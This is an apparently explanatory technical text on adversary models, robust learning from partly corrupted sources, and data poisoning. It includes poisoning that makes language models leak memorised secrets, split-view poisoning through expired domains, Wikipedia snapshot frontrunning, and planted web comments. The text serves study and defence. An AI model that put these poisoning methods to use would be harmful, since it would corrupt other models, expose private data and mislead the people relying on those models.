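Here p is the probability of an acceptable result when nobody attacks. If the flood service makes the right decision in 98% of storms without an attacker, and an attacker can make it fail in 10%, the attacker's advantage is 10 minus 2, or 8 percentage points. Without the subtraction, an unreliable system's ordinary failures would be attributed to an attacker.

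The weak point is φ. Whether a guess about an encrypted message was right can be checked mechanically, but Villa and colleagues concede that nobody can implement φ for a general AI system. φ is easier to implement for some parts of the flood service. Anyone can check afterwards whether the river passed 4 metres, though people may disagree about whether a draft warning was clear enough.

An adversary model can define stealth through a separate game. In *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), a defender tries to distinguish a set of retrieved documents that contains planted passages from a clean set. The attack is stealthier when the defender's accuracy is closer to that of random guessing.

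### Extra fields for many sources

A corrupt agency can alter all of its own records but no one else's, so a limit on the total number of altered records is a poor model of it. Konstantinov and colleagues instead consider N sources with m examples each, and let the adversary corrupt some of them in any way. If G is the set of untouched sources, the fraction of corrupted sources is α = (N − |G|)/N.

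Fixed-set and flexible-set adversaries differ in when the sources are chosen. A fixed-set adversary can corrupt only a set of sources that does not depend on the data, like hackers who have broken into certain partners' computers. A flexible-set adversary looks at all the data and then chooses which sources to corrupt, up to a limit.

An attacker who chose two of the twelve gauges in advance and corrupted them raised the median by 2.5 cm on average. A flexible-set adversary would replace the two lowest readings, raising the median by 4.2 cm. The difference between the two attackers' effects grows when only a few sources hold the crucial information. If a cloudburst hits one tributary and only the two gauges there register it, an attacker who picks two gauges at random beforehand has a 1 in 66 chance of choosing both, while a flexible-set adversary always chooses them.

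An adversary model also specifies whether corrupted sources collude. Konstantinov and colleagues' adversary is a single function of all the data, so its corrupted sources automatically work together. Without coordination, two vandals might push their gauges in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out.

Another field in the adversary model specifies how much of the honest sources' data the adversary can see. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it impractical for an adversary to see all of this data in federated learning, but many authorities publish their river readings online.

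Konstantinov and colleagues assume for simplicity that every source supplies the same amount of data. Suppose nine agencies send the flood service 1,000 records each and the tenth sends 90,000. The tenth agency is 10% of the sources but supplies 91% of the records, so it will dominate any model that weights all records equally. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping each participant's data was a highly effective defence against falsified training data.

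Finally, α means little if the attacker can create new sources. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), an outsider with no access to an AI research system uploads a corrupted dataset, which the system may later find and use. If the flood service let volunteers register gauges, an attacker who controlled three of the original twelve could register six fake ones and control half of the total.

Changing a single entry in an adversary model can overturn a conclusion. Shejwalkar and colleagues observed that attack studies had assumed control of up to 25% of participants. For Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean controlling 250 million phones. They considered 0.1% realistic for attackers who can only falsify data and 0.01% for those who control a phone's software. At these levels, accuracy on a handwriting task fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when attackers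 falsified data and to 73.4% when they controlled the software, even when the server simply averaged participants' updates. They concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice. The ten-point loss without defences hardly supports that, but with simple defences the loss was mostly below 1%, even when attackers controlled 1% of participants.

### Three attackers with one goal

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) specifies three attackers who all want a language model to reveal a secret, such as a Social Security number, from a training record they have never seen. The poisoning makes the model memorise that record unusually strongly. Each attacker knows the record's format, can only query the finished model, and must leave its general performance intact to avoid detection.

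The attackers differ in their access to training. A training insider can change the training procedure, while a data contributor can only add examples. A federated attacker controls one of ten participants, and an honest participant holds the secret.

The researchers tested nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters and counted how many of 100 secrets each would produce with a probability above 50%. In ordinary training, the count was at most 1 without poisoning and at least 99 with the training insider's attack. The federated participant reached between 83 and 100, depending on the model. For the data contributor, the paper reports 86% in one place and up to 100% in another. An attacker therefore loses little by giving up access to the training procedure, the hardest thing to obtain. The models were small or old by current standards, so the rates may not hold for the largest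 systems.

The stated knowledge is incomplete. In the paper's example, the poisoned records name the person whose number the attacker wants, so the attacker must know more than the format. The data contributor also prepares the poison on a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's. Knowledge of the architecture belongs under FAIL's algorithm entry, and the attack might work less well if the attacker guesses it poorly. The attack worked best with about 100 poisoned examples per secret, and using 500 or 1,000 weakened it. An adversary model should therefore state the budget as a maximum, "up to n", since an attacker may do better by using less.

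Differential privacy, a training method that limits any single record's influence on a model, stopped the models from producing the secrets. But when the attacker could also see the model's loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts a given text, the attacker could recover secrets again. A defence that works when users see only text may fail if the service also returns such scores.

### A specification for the flood service

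The table specifies three adversaries for the flood service. The gauge tamperer attacks live readings, the dishonest agency attacks the training archive, and the outside publisher attacks the news reports that the language model retrieves.

| Field | Gauge tamperer | Dishonest agency | Outside publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Integrity: suppress a flood warning | Integrity: low forecasts for one tributary | Integrity: a draft that wrongly calls the river safe |
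| Attacker wins if | The river is above 4.2 m and the combined reading is below 4 m | The forecast for a chosen storm is at least 50 cm lower than without the attack | The draft advises against a warning although the gauges and forecast show a flood |
| Stage | Deployment | Training | Deployment |
| Capability | Testing data control | Training data control | Testing data control |
| Knowledge | Aggregation rule and all filters | Features, learning method and all checks | Search tool, typical prompts and all filters, but not the model's parameters |
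| Corruptible sources | 3 of 12 gauges (α = 25%) | 1 of 10 agencies (α = 10%) | Its own websites |
| Choice of sources | Flexible-set | Fixed-set | Fixed-set |
| Collusion | Yes | None, as it acts alone | Yes, among its own sites |
| Sight of honest data | All current readings | Its own records and published archives | All published news |
| Permitted changes | Any value from 0 to 10 m | Any content in its own records | Any text |
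| Volume per source | One reading per gauge every 15 minutes | 1,000 records a month | One page per site per storm |
| New sources | None | None | Up to five websites |
| Stealth constraint | None | Overall accuracy falls by at most 1% | Pages look like ordinary news to a person |

The limit of three gauges needs a reason. Suppose the gauges use four separate radio networks, with three gauges on each, and the service assumes that an attacker can break into only one network. The attacker can watch the published readings before choosing which one. Allowing the attacker to corrupt any three gauges, even if they are on different networks, simplifies the calculation and is safer because it overestimates what the attacker can do.

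The 20 cm margin in the winning condition excludes trivial wins. Without it, a tamperer could win by shifting the result a centimetre whenever the river stood at 4.01 metres.

This specification lets the service compare aggregation rules. Suppose the river is 4.2 metres above normal at every gauge. If the service takes the mean, three readings of zero lower the result by about 1.05 metres, and the attacker succeeds. If it takes the median, the best attack is to replace the three highest readings with zeros. The drop averages about 7 cm and exceeds 20 cm less than 1% of the time.

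The table also leaves out some adversaries, which the service should list. It does not cover the company that trained the language model or someone who controls the server that combines the readings. Privacy and misuse are missing too, and would need their own columns.

### Are worst-case adversaries realistic?

Critics object that researchers defend against attackers who don't exist. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About 72% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said the data were public. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers from an earlier review, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data. Few participants got that share of their data from public sources, as most used either a lot of public data or none.

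Grosse and colleagues still found that all six attacks they examined, including poisoning, backdoors and adversarial inputs, were possible against some of the participants' systems. Almost half of the participants adapted models from third parties, through which attackers could compromise a system without access to the company's own data. The survey did not include people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so we can probably learn little from it about systems that retrieve documents from the web.

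Other critics focus on what the attacker is assumed to know. Many attacks in research use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real intruders using these attacks. It therefore considers most defences against them too resource-intensive for what they achieve. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep whichever works best. That is plausible, but it may take many more queries, so whether it is feasible depends on the attacker's query budget.

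*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that researchers often overestimate attackers by overlooking limits in real systems. For example, if a server picks 10% of participants at random each round, a compromised participant can act in only about one round in ten. The flood service would not have this protection, because it has only ten agencies and would probably use all of them every round.

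The standard argument for worst-case assumptions goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning, calling it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret. A system that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, but the reverse does not hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends the somewhat weaker assumption that every attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

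Secrecy can still help. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes using secrecy as one measure among many from relying on it as the main protection, which it calls risky at best. The evidence for the usual view is also weaker than its popularity suggests. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) points out that the arguments for it rest on claims about economics and human behaviour, and would be more convincing with firmer theoretical or empirical support.

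Kerckhoffs' argument applies to an attacker's knowledge but not to their power. An attacker can learn a rule for discarding readings from a manual, a former employee or a lucky guess, but can't gain control of 250 million phones that way. The critics' objection to large corrupted fractions is therefore stronger than their objection to well-informed attackers. A sensible adversary model assumes that the attacker knows the defence, and uses evidence about the particular system to set limits on the attacker's power.

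The flood service's 30 cm filter would be a poor secret because a tamperer could discover it by sending slightly different readings each day and watching whether the published river level moved. The service also could not easily change the rule once it was known. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts a secret if the defender can replace it after a leak and attackers cannot learn it through queries. For instance, the service could pick three gauges at random each week for an unannounced inspection, and pick again if someone leaked the list.

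## What can be learned when some sources are corrupted

Suppose two of the flood service's ten agencies send false records. If the service pools all the archives before training, part of the error may remain however much data it collects. If it keeps track of which agency sent each record, and fewer than half of the agencies are corrupt, the error can shrink towards the lowest level its models can reach.

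Both results belong to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner receives examples and picks a rule from a fixed set of candidates, for instance a rule that predicts from today's weather whether the river will flood tomorrow. The rule's error is the share of new cases it gets wrong. A set of candidates is PAC-learnable if, given enough examples, the learner can pick a rule whose error is arbitrarily close to the best candidate's, with a probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

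### The limits of a single pool

Kearns and Li studied a model in which each record has a probability α of coming from the adversary. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α) in this model, unless the set of candidates is trivially simple. At α = 10%, the limit is about 11%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data. In a simplified version, two candidate rules differ only on storms that drop rain on melting snow. Rule A predicts a flood after such a storm and rule B does not. If A is right, the adversary adds records of rain-on-snow storms without floods, and if B is right, it adds records of them with floods. Suppose the adversary controls 10% of the pool and rain-on-snow storms make up 11.1% of real cases. Honest records of these storms then fill 10% of the pool, and the adversary can fill its own 10% with records showing the opposite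 outcome. In both situations, the pool contains as many rain-on-snow storms with floods as without, so whichever rule the learner picks may be wrong about all of them.

More data does not break the tie, because the honest and false records grow at the same rate. The limit is a worst case, though. If snow storms made up 30% of real cases, honest records of them would outnumber false ones by 27 to 10, and the learner could follow the majority. If they made up 2%, the false records could easily outnumber the honest ones but would cause an error of only 2%. That error may still be disastrous for a flood service, since the rare storms are the ones that matter.

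Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, studied a stronger adversary, who sees the whole dataset before choosing which records to replace. The limit rises to 2α, or 20% when α is 10%. This adversary can remove honest records of snow storms and add false ones. If the storms make up 20% of the pool, rewriting half of them is enough to produce a tie.

Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records comes very close to both limits, so a cleverer algorithm that must give definite answers would gain almost nothing. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) showed that a model that answers with probabilities can do better. For the tied snow storms, it can give a 50% chance of a flood, and if its answers are drawn with that probability, it gets about half of the storms wrong instead of possibly all of them. Against Kearns and Li's adversary, the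 best achievable error is half the old limit, or 5.6% at α = 10%. Research from 1999 had shown that nothing lower was possible, but its algorithm removed only a seventh of the error with a reasonable number of examples.

Against the stronger adversary, Blanc lowered the limit from 2α to 1.5α and proved that this is optimal for a learner that must handle any mixture of inputs. The limit falls to α if the learner knows how often each kind of input occurs or has a large enough sample of trustworthy inputs without outcomes. The flood service might get such a sample from rainfall radar and snow surveys, which show how common snow storms are without relying on any agency's river records. Even then, if α is 10%, an error of 10% remains that more data will not reduce.

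### Filtering by source

Konstantinov and colleagues showed that knowing which source supplied each record changes what can be learned. In their setting, N sources each supply m records, and k of the sources are clean. If k is more than half of N, and the set of candidates is learnable by ordinary standards, the learner's error can approach that of the best candidate as m grows, even if the number of sources stays at, say, ten.

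Their algorithm relies on a measure called discrepancy. To compare agencies i and j, it takes each candidate rule h, works out how often the rule is wrong on each agency's records, and finds the largest gap:

d(i, j) = max |errorᵢ(h) − errorⱼ(h)| over all candidate rules h

For example, if the rule "snow storms never cause floods" is wrong on 2% of one agency's records and 9% of another's, the discrepancy between the two is at least 7 percentage points. Differences that no candidate rule can pick up, such as the format of a gauge's serial number, do not count. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

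1. Measure the discrepancy between every pair of sources. Ten agencies make 45 pairs.
2. Trust a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold, set to the largest gap that chance is likely to produce between two clean sources.
3. Merge the records of all trusted sources and train on them in the ordinary way.

Clean agencies draw their records from the same distribution, so the discrepancies between them are small. They are also in the majority, so each has enough clean partners to pass the test. A corrupted agency can pass too, but only if its records stay close to those of at least one clean agency. Every candidate rule then has nearly the same error on the corrupted records as on clean ones, so training on them does limited harm and the filter does not need to exclude every corrupted agency.

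An attacker can still aim just below the threshold, as with the flood service's 30 cm filter for gauges. That filter was fixed, but this threshold falls as the archives grow, because chance differences shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of records per agency. They are about 10 percentage points with 100 records per agency and 1 point with 10,000. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and all the honest data.

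Against a fixed-set adversary, who picks the sources without regard to the data, the error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most about

1/√(km) + α/√m

where α is the corrupted fraction of sources. The first term is the usual price of learning from a limited amount of clean data, here km records. The second is the price of the adversary. For ten agencies with 10,000 records each, two of them corrupted, k is 8 and α is 0.2. The terms are 0.0035 and 0.002, which add up to about 0.0055. A single clean agency that trained on its own records would get 1/√10,000, or 0.01. By this measure an honest agency gains from sharing data even though two of its partners are lying.

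For the flexible-set adversary, who inspects all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the proof gives a second term of α^(1/4)/√m. Konstantinov and colleagues believe the fourth root comes from their proof method and that a better proof would remove it.

| Corrupted agencies out of ten | Bound, fixed-set adversary | Bound, flexible-set adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
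| 1 | 0.0043 | 0.0090 |
| 2 | 0.0055 | 0.0102 |
| 3 | 0.0068 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 0.0120 |
| 5 or more | No guarantee | No guarantee |

All these figures leave out constants and logarithms, which makes the filter look better than it is. The full bound for yes-or-no predictions has two parts, and only the first depends on how flexible the candidate rules are. At 95% confidence, the second part is about 0.065 for the ten agencies with two corrupted and 0.054 for one clean agency alone. The first part is about the same for both, so the proof doesn't guarantee that sharing helps when two of the ten agencies are corrupted. It does guarantee this when only one is corrupted, because the second part falls to 0.042 and the first part shrinks as well. These are upper limits, and the true errors may be much lower in every case.

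The learner does not need to know α. If every agency is honest, the bound is the usual one for 100,000 clean records, apart from constants, so the filter reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Why merging first loses the guarantee

Konstantinov and colleagues' second theorem shows that a fixed-set adversary can defeat any learner that merges all the records and then applies a method for a single dataset, even one designed to resist outliers. For some distributions of data, the error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) more than one time in twenty, regardless of the number of records. With two corrupted agencies out of ten, that is an error of about 3%. The filter therefore doesn't succeed just because the adversary is weaker and can't touch the records of the other eight agencies.

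Merging the files discards information about which agency reported each storm. Suppose snow storms make up 2% of real cases and always cause floods. The eight honest agencies have 200 snow storms each on file, for a total of 1,600. The two corrupt agencies each submit 800 invented snow storms without floods. The merged file then has 1,600 snow storms with floods and 1,600 without, so the learner can only guess whether a snow storm will cause a flood. In the separate files, eight agencies report that snow storms cause floods and two report that they don't. Those two also report four times as many snow storms as any other agency.

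Pipelines commonly merge data from different sources, and many also shuffle it, after which nobody can tell which source each record came from. Storing a source label with each record adds almost no overhead and lets the operator filter by source later.

### Why more sources are not enough

The third theorem sets a limit that no algorithm can beat, even with the source labels. For some distributions, a fixed-set adversary can push the error above α/(8m) with probability greater than 1/20. This bound does not depend on the number of sources, so if the corrupted fraction stays the same, recruiting more sources can't bring the error down to zero unless each source also supplies more data.

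The limit is negligible for ten agencies with 10,000 records each (0.0000025), but it matters when each source has few records. Suppose the flood service could get ten million records from either a million volunteers with ten records each or ten agencies with a million each. If 20% of the sources are corrupt in either case, the filter's bound, again leaving out constants, is 0.064 for the volunteers and 0.0006 for the agencies. Ten records are too few to distinguish an honest volunteer with odd weather from a dishonest one. With one record per source, the labels add no information to the pooled records.

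The proven lower bound for the volunteers is 0.0025, far below the filter's 0.064, so a better algorithm might exist. Researchers know more precisely how error depends on source size in a simpler problem. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) studies estimating how often each of several categories occurs from many batches of m samples, where a fraction α of the batches is corrupt. It sets a target error of no less than about α√(log(1/α)/m). At α = 20%, this is 0.08 for batches of ten and 0.0025 for batches of 10,000. This formula also does not include the number of batches.

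A fixed number of corrupt sources is less of a problem. If two agencies are corrupt and the service recruits a hundred honest ones, α falls from 20% to under 2%, and the adversary's effect shrinks with it. But an attacker may be able to keep α from falling by fabricating more sources.

### When honest sources differ

The filter assumes that all honest agencies draw their records from one distribution, which may not be true in practice. An agency that covers a mountain valley records more snowstorms than one on the coast, and the filter may reject it for that reason alone. In the theorem, an honest agency with unusual data counts as corrupted. If three of the ten agencies are in the mountains and two others are lying, only five share a distribution, and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

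In *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, Qiao (2018) assumed that honest sources may see different kinds of cases, but that one true rule is right for all of them. He proved that a single liar can then make it impossible to learn one shared model, even from unlimited data. Suppose only agencies 1 and 2 ever see snow storms. Agency 1 reports that they cause floods and agency 2 reports that they don't. One of them is lying, but the other eight agencies' data can't show which.

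Qiao's solution is to give each source its own model, fitted to that source's records. An agency that falsifies its records gets a bad model but harms nobody else. This would suit ten agencies that each issue their own forecasts, but it doesn't help a service that has to publish one warning for the whole river.

Sources can be trained on together even when each needs its own model. Qiao's algorithm looks for a group of at least 90% of the sources whose records one rule fits perfectly. It tests that rule on fresh records from every source, assigns it to each source where it works, and repeats the search with the rest. Once corrupted sources could make up more than a tenth of those left, it trains a separate model for each remaining source. If a fraction α of n sources is corrupted, the total data needed is about αn + ln n times what one source would need alone, again ignoring constants. For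 1,000 sources with 5% corrupted, that is about 57 times what one source would need, compared with 1,000 times if every model were trained separately. The result assumes that the records contain no honest mistakes and that the number of sources is not too large relative to the complexity of the rules.

The αn part is unavoidable in the worst case because each corrupted source can imitate an honest source with unusual data. The learner must then collect enough records from each such source to train a separate model, in case the source is honest.

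Differences between sources increase the amount of data needed even when every source is honest. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, studied learners that must do well on every source at once when some labels are wrong at random. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the data needed for a single source, but quadruples it for several different sources unless the learner trains on each one separately. A mixed group of agencies may therefore need far larger archives than the ten-agency calculation suggests.

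*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) also allows sources to differ, and studies how much harm an attacker can always do, whatever the learning algorithm. Take any bad outcome, such as the trained model missing a particular storm, that would have probability μ without an attack. An attacker who fully controls a suitably chosen fraction α of the sources can raise that probability to about μ^(1 − α). If two of ten agencies are corrupt and μ is 5%, the attacker can raise it to at least 9%. If the honest data has no false labels, the attacker doesn't need any either, because it can select from records that an honest source might have sent.

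This is consistent with the filter's guarantee because the attack only amplifies a risk that already exists. If μ is 0.01%, the same formula gives 0.06%. When all honest sources share one distribution and supply plenty of data, the chance of a bad model is close to zero before the attack and remains so after it. When sources differ, the original risk may remain large however much data they supply.

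### Unequal sources and unreliable labels

Using a single fraction α assumes that all sources are equally exposed, though an attacker may find a remote gauge much easier to reach than one inside a police station. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) gives each sample its own probability of corruption. It shows that above a certain probability, an adversary can make a sample useless by making it look the same whichever of the possible answers is true. This threshold is lower when the possible answers are closer together. In one calculation with normally distributed data, it is 1 − e^(−x), where x grows with the distance between the answers. Samples become useless at a 63% chance of corruption when x = 1, and at just under 10% when x = 0.1. A gauge with a given chance of corruption may therefore be good enough to tell a flood from a drought but useless for telling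 4.0 metres from 4.1.

All of these methods also require knowing which records came from the same source. The flood service can probably rely on signed files from ten agencies, but it could easily mistake one publisher's websites for several sources. It could also mistake a national data portal for a single source, in which case one bad contributor can make it reject the whole portal.

*Defense via Consensus* (2026) extends the idea to language models that developers adapt with datasets from several suppliers. The developer knows who supplied each dataset but not who is reliable. A dataset may teach the skill the developer wants, and it may also, by accident or by design, teach something unwanted, such as promoting a product. The defence requires that more sources teach the wanted skill than teach any single unwanted behaviour.

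This condition is weaker than requiring an honest majority. Suppose the flood service trains its drafting model on warnings from ten agencies. Four of them teach clear evacuation advice, three slip in praise for one contractor, and the other three praise another. Six of the ten sources are bad, but the condition holds because the four good sources outnumber each group of three. If all six had colluded to praise the same contractor, the condition would fail. The developer can't check the condition directly because it doesn't observe which sources teach what, so relying on the condition means betting that the bad sources don't all teach the same thing.

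### What the algorithms cost to run

The filtering theorem covers what an algorithm can learn but not how long learning takes. To measure the discrepancy between two sources exactly, the learner must find the candidate rule with the largest gap between them. This is easy with a short list of rules, but nobody knows how to do it exactly for a large neural network. The theorem's guarantee does not cover errors from an approximate search, which may miss that rule, underestimate the gap, and let a corrupted source pass the filter.

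Qiao's algorithm may have to try every group that contains at least 90% of the sources. With ten agencies there are only 11 such groups, but with 50 there are about 2.4 million, and each one may require a training run. He conjectured that no fast algorithm can save much data when the number of corrupted sources grows with the total number of sources. His evidence is that finding a large group of sources with consistent records resembles finding a large group of mutual friends in a network, which is known to be hard even to approximate.

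Limited computing power can also make the adversary's timing matter more. With unlimited computation, an adversary who sees the pool before choosing records does at most moderately more damage than one who gets random records, as the limits of 2α and α/(1 − α) show. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* compares what fast algorithms can do against each adversary. The two are still nearly equivalent if an algorithm must work for any distribution of inputs, but the gap can be arbitrarily large if it only has to work for one known distribution. For example, there is a learning problem that a fast algorithm can solve when an adversary corrupts random records, but on which no fast algorithm does noticeably better than guessing when an adversary chooses a thousandth as many.

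This relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and on artificial learning problems built for the proof. The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that are unaffected by adding two records with the same input and opposite labels. Still, a designer who assumes random corruption because the math is simpler has no general assurance that the result will carry over.

### Using a small trusted dataset

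If five of the ten agencies are corrupt and agree with one another, the service sees two groups of five and can't tell from their reports alone which group is honest. It can find out by checking the reports against data it trusts. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) assumes that the learner has a small reference dataset known to be clean. For the flood service, this might be a few hundred river levels that its own staff read by eye.

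Their method gives each source i a weight wᵢ and chooses the weights to minimise

Σ wᵢ dᵢ + λ √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the discrepancy between source i and the reference data, mᵢ is the number of records from source i, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The first sum favours sources that resemble the reference data, and the second favours spreading the weight over many records, which reduces random error. If λ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the source most like the reference data. If λ is very large, every record counts equally, as in a merged pool. The learner picks λ by testing values on the reference data, then trains on the weighted records. This method does not require a majority of the sources to be honest.

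Konstantinov and Lampert tested the method on recognising attributes such as "black" in 37,322 photographs of animals. They set aside part of the collection for testing and split the rest into a reference set of 500 photographs and 59 outside sources of 500 each. They varied the number of corrupted sources, up to all 59, and corrupted them in one of six ways, for example by blurring the pictures or shuffling the labels. The 85 attributes and six kinds of corruption gave 510 combinations for each number of corrupted sources.

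With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the weighted method clearly beat training on the reference set alone in 442 of 510 combinations and tied in the other 68. It clearly beat training on all the data in 468 and tied in 42. Three median-based methods did reasonably well while most sources were clean, but with 50 corrupted they lost in at least 502 combinations. With all 59 sources corrupted, the weighted method did about as well as training on the reference set alone, which is the best one could hope for.

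A second experiment used many dissimilar sources and no attacker. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews for each of 957 Amazon products, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. The weighted method misclassified 28.9% of the test reviews, slightly fewer than the 30.1% misclassified using the trusted reviews alone. Merging all the reviews raised the error to 31.2%, even without an attacker.

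The corruptions in the photograph experiment were crude, and none was designed to get around the weighting. The theory behind the method is also weaker than for the pairwise filter, because it assumes that each corrupt source draws its records at random from some bad distribution. A real attacker could choose every record after studying the honest data. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works against broken or careless sources, but much weaker evidence that it works against an adaptive attacker.

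The smaller the reference set, the larger a corruption must be for the service to detect it. With 100 records, chance alone can produce differences of around 10 percentage points, so a source that is off by 3 points will look normal. The reference set is also an obvious target, because whoever corrupts it decides which sources the service trusts. If agencies want to keep their records private, the service can send them the reference data and let them compute their own discrepancies. But a dishonest agency could report a false number, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest protected hardware to ensure the calculation is correct. The hardware would not stop the agency from using the reference data to work out which false records would look normal.

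In some systems, each participant's own experience serves as a kind of trusted data. In *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, Christiano (2016) studied users who face similar decisions and share what they have learned about which experts to follow. When all users are honest and want similar things, his algorithm does as well as pooling their data. Adding more users never makes the results significantly worse, even if the overwhelming majority are adversaries.

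## Poisoning training data collected from the web

The filter for ten agencies works because the flood service knows who sent each record and most of the agencies are honest. The company that trained the service's language model can't rely on either condition for its web text. Anyone can add to that text by publishing a page, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet such data fully. To exploit this, an attacker must get enough planted text into the corpus to change the model.

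### Web addresses that change hands

Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, publishers of large image datasets usually release a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion images, was built without manual labelling. Software searched copies of web pages for images with captions and found 20 to 30 billion candidates. It then downloaded them, removed duplicates and broken files, and kept the pairs in which an AI model judged that the image and caption matched.

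The pictures at the listed web addresses can change after the list is published. If a website's owner stops renewing its domain name, anyone can buy it. The new owner can then serve a different picture, still paired with the original caption, to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content at the same address. Checks before publication can't stop it because they cover only the original picture.

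At July 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains that hosted at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million. New datasets are vulnerable too, because domains can expire while the images are being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out in 2022, expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

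"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" also tested whether replacing a small number of pictures can corrupt a model, using an image model trained on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target labels, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. In six cases, the model then gave a chosen photograph the intended wrong label. A similar attack made a safety filter reject nine out of ten harmless pictures. In both tests, the domain names that hosted the replaced pictures would have cost at most $1,000. A search of two datasets found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

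### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia is harder to corrupt permanently, because volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But AI developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which come out twice a month. If a false edit is in place when the snapshot software copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

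In 2022, the software copied the English articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady rate, over nearly a day. From the previous snapshot, the researchers could usually predict when the software would reach an article to within about half an hour. An attacker has to edit before the article is copied, but late enough that the edit is unlikely to be corrected first. The researchers estimated that with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot, so an attacker who edited every article once could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%.

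The researchers based these figures on past edits and did not alter any articles. An attacker is unlikely to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users, and because the researchers chose the best timing with hindsight. However, they allowed only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could try again.

### What hashes and delays can fix

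Publishers can stop split-view poisoning by listing a cryptographic hash of each image next to its address. The download software then discards any image whose hash no longer matches, including images that a website has harmlessly resized or re-encoded. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the original hash. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets added hashes, though the check was optional in the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

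Wikipedia could counter frontrunning by copying its articles in random order, so that attackers would have to keep their edits in place for the whole day. It could also delay each snapshot and apply corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the share that survives from 50% to 10%. The delay helps less with articles that few people watch, and not at all with changes that look correct to human readers.

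Both defences depend on a clean version from before the attack. The hash records the original picture, and the editors restore the original article. An open crawl, such as the copies of billions of pages that Common Crawl publishes, often has no clean version. If the attacker wrote the page, it was poisoned from the start, and a hash would only confirm that it hasn't changed since it was first crawled. Waiting for a correction doesn't help either, because no moderator is responsible for the page. A crawler also can't treat changes as suspicious, since ordinary pages change all the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest the same consensus check as the NSA guidance but leave the details to future work.

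### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't even need a website, because many sites publish comments from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the result through the text extractor and filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters:

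0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would succeed. The filters rejected most pages for properties such as odd word lengths, repetition, a language other than English and low quality, not because they recognised an attack. Even with their original comments, only 7.2% of the pages passed. Attackers could not use advertisements, because Common Crawl saves pages before the scripts that load the ads have run.

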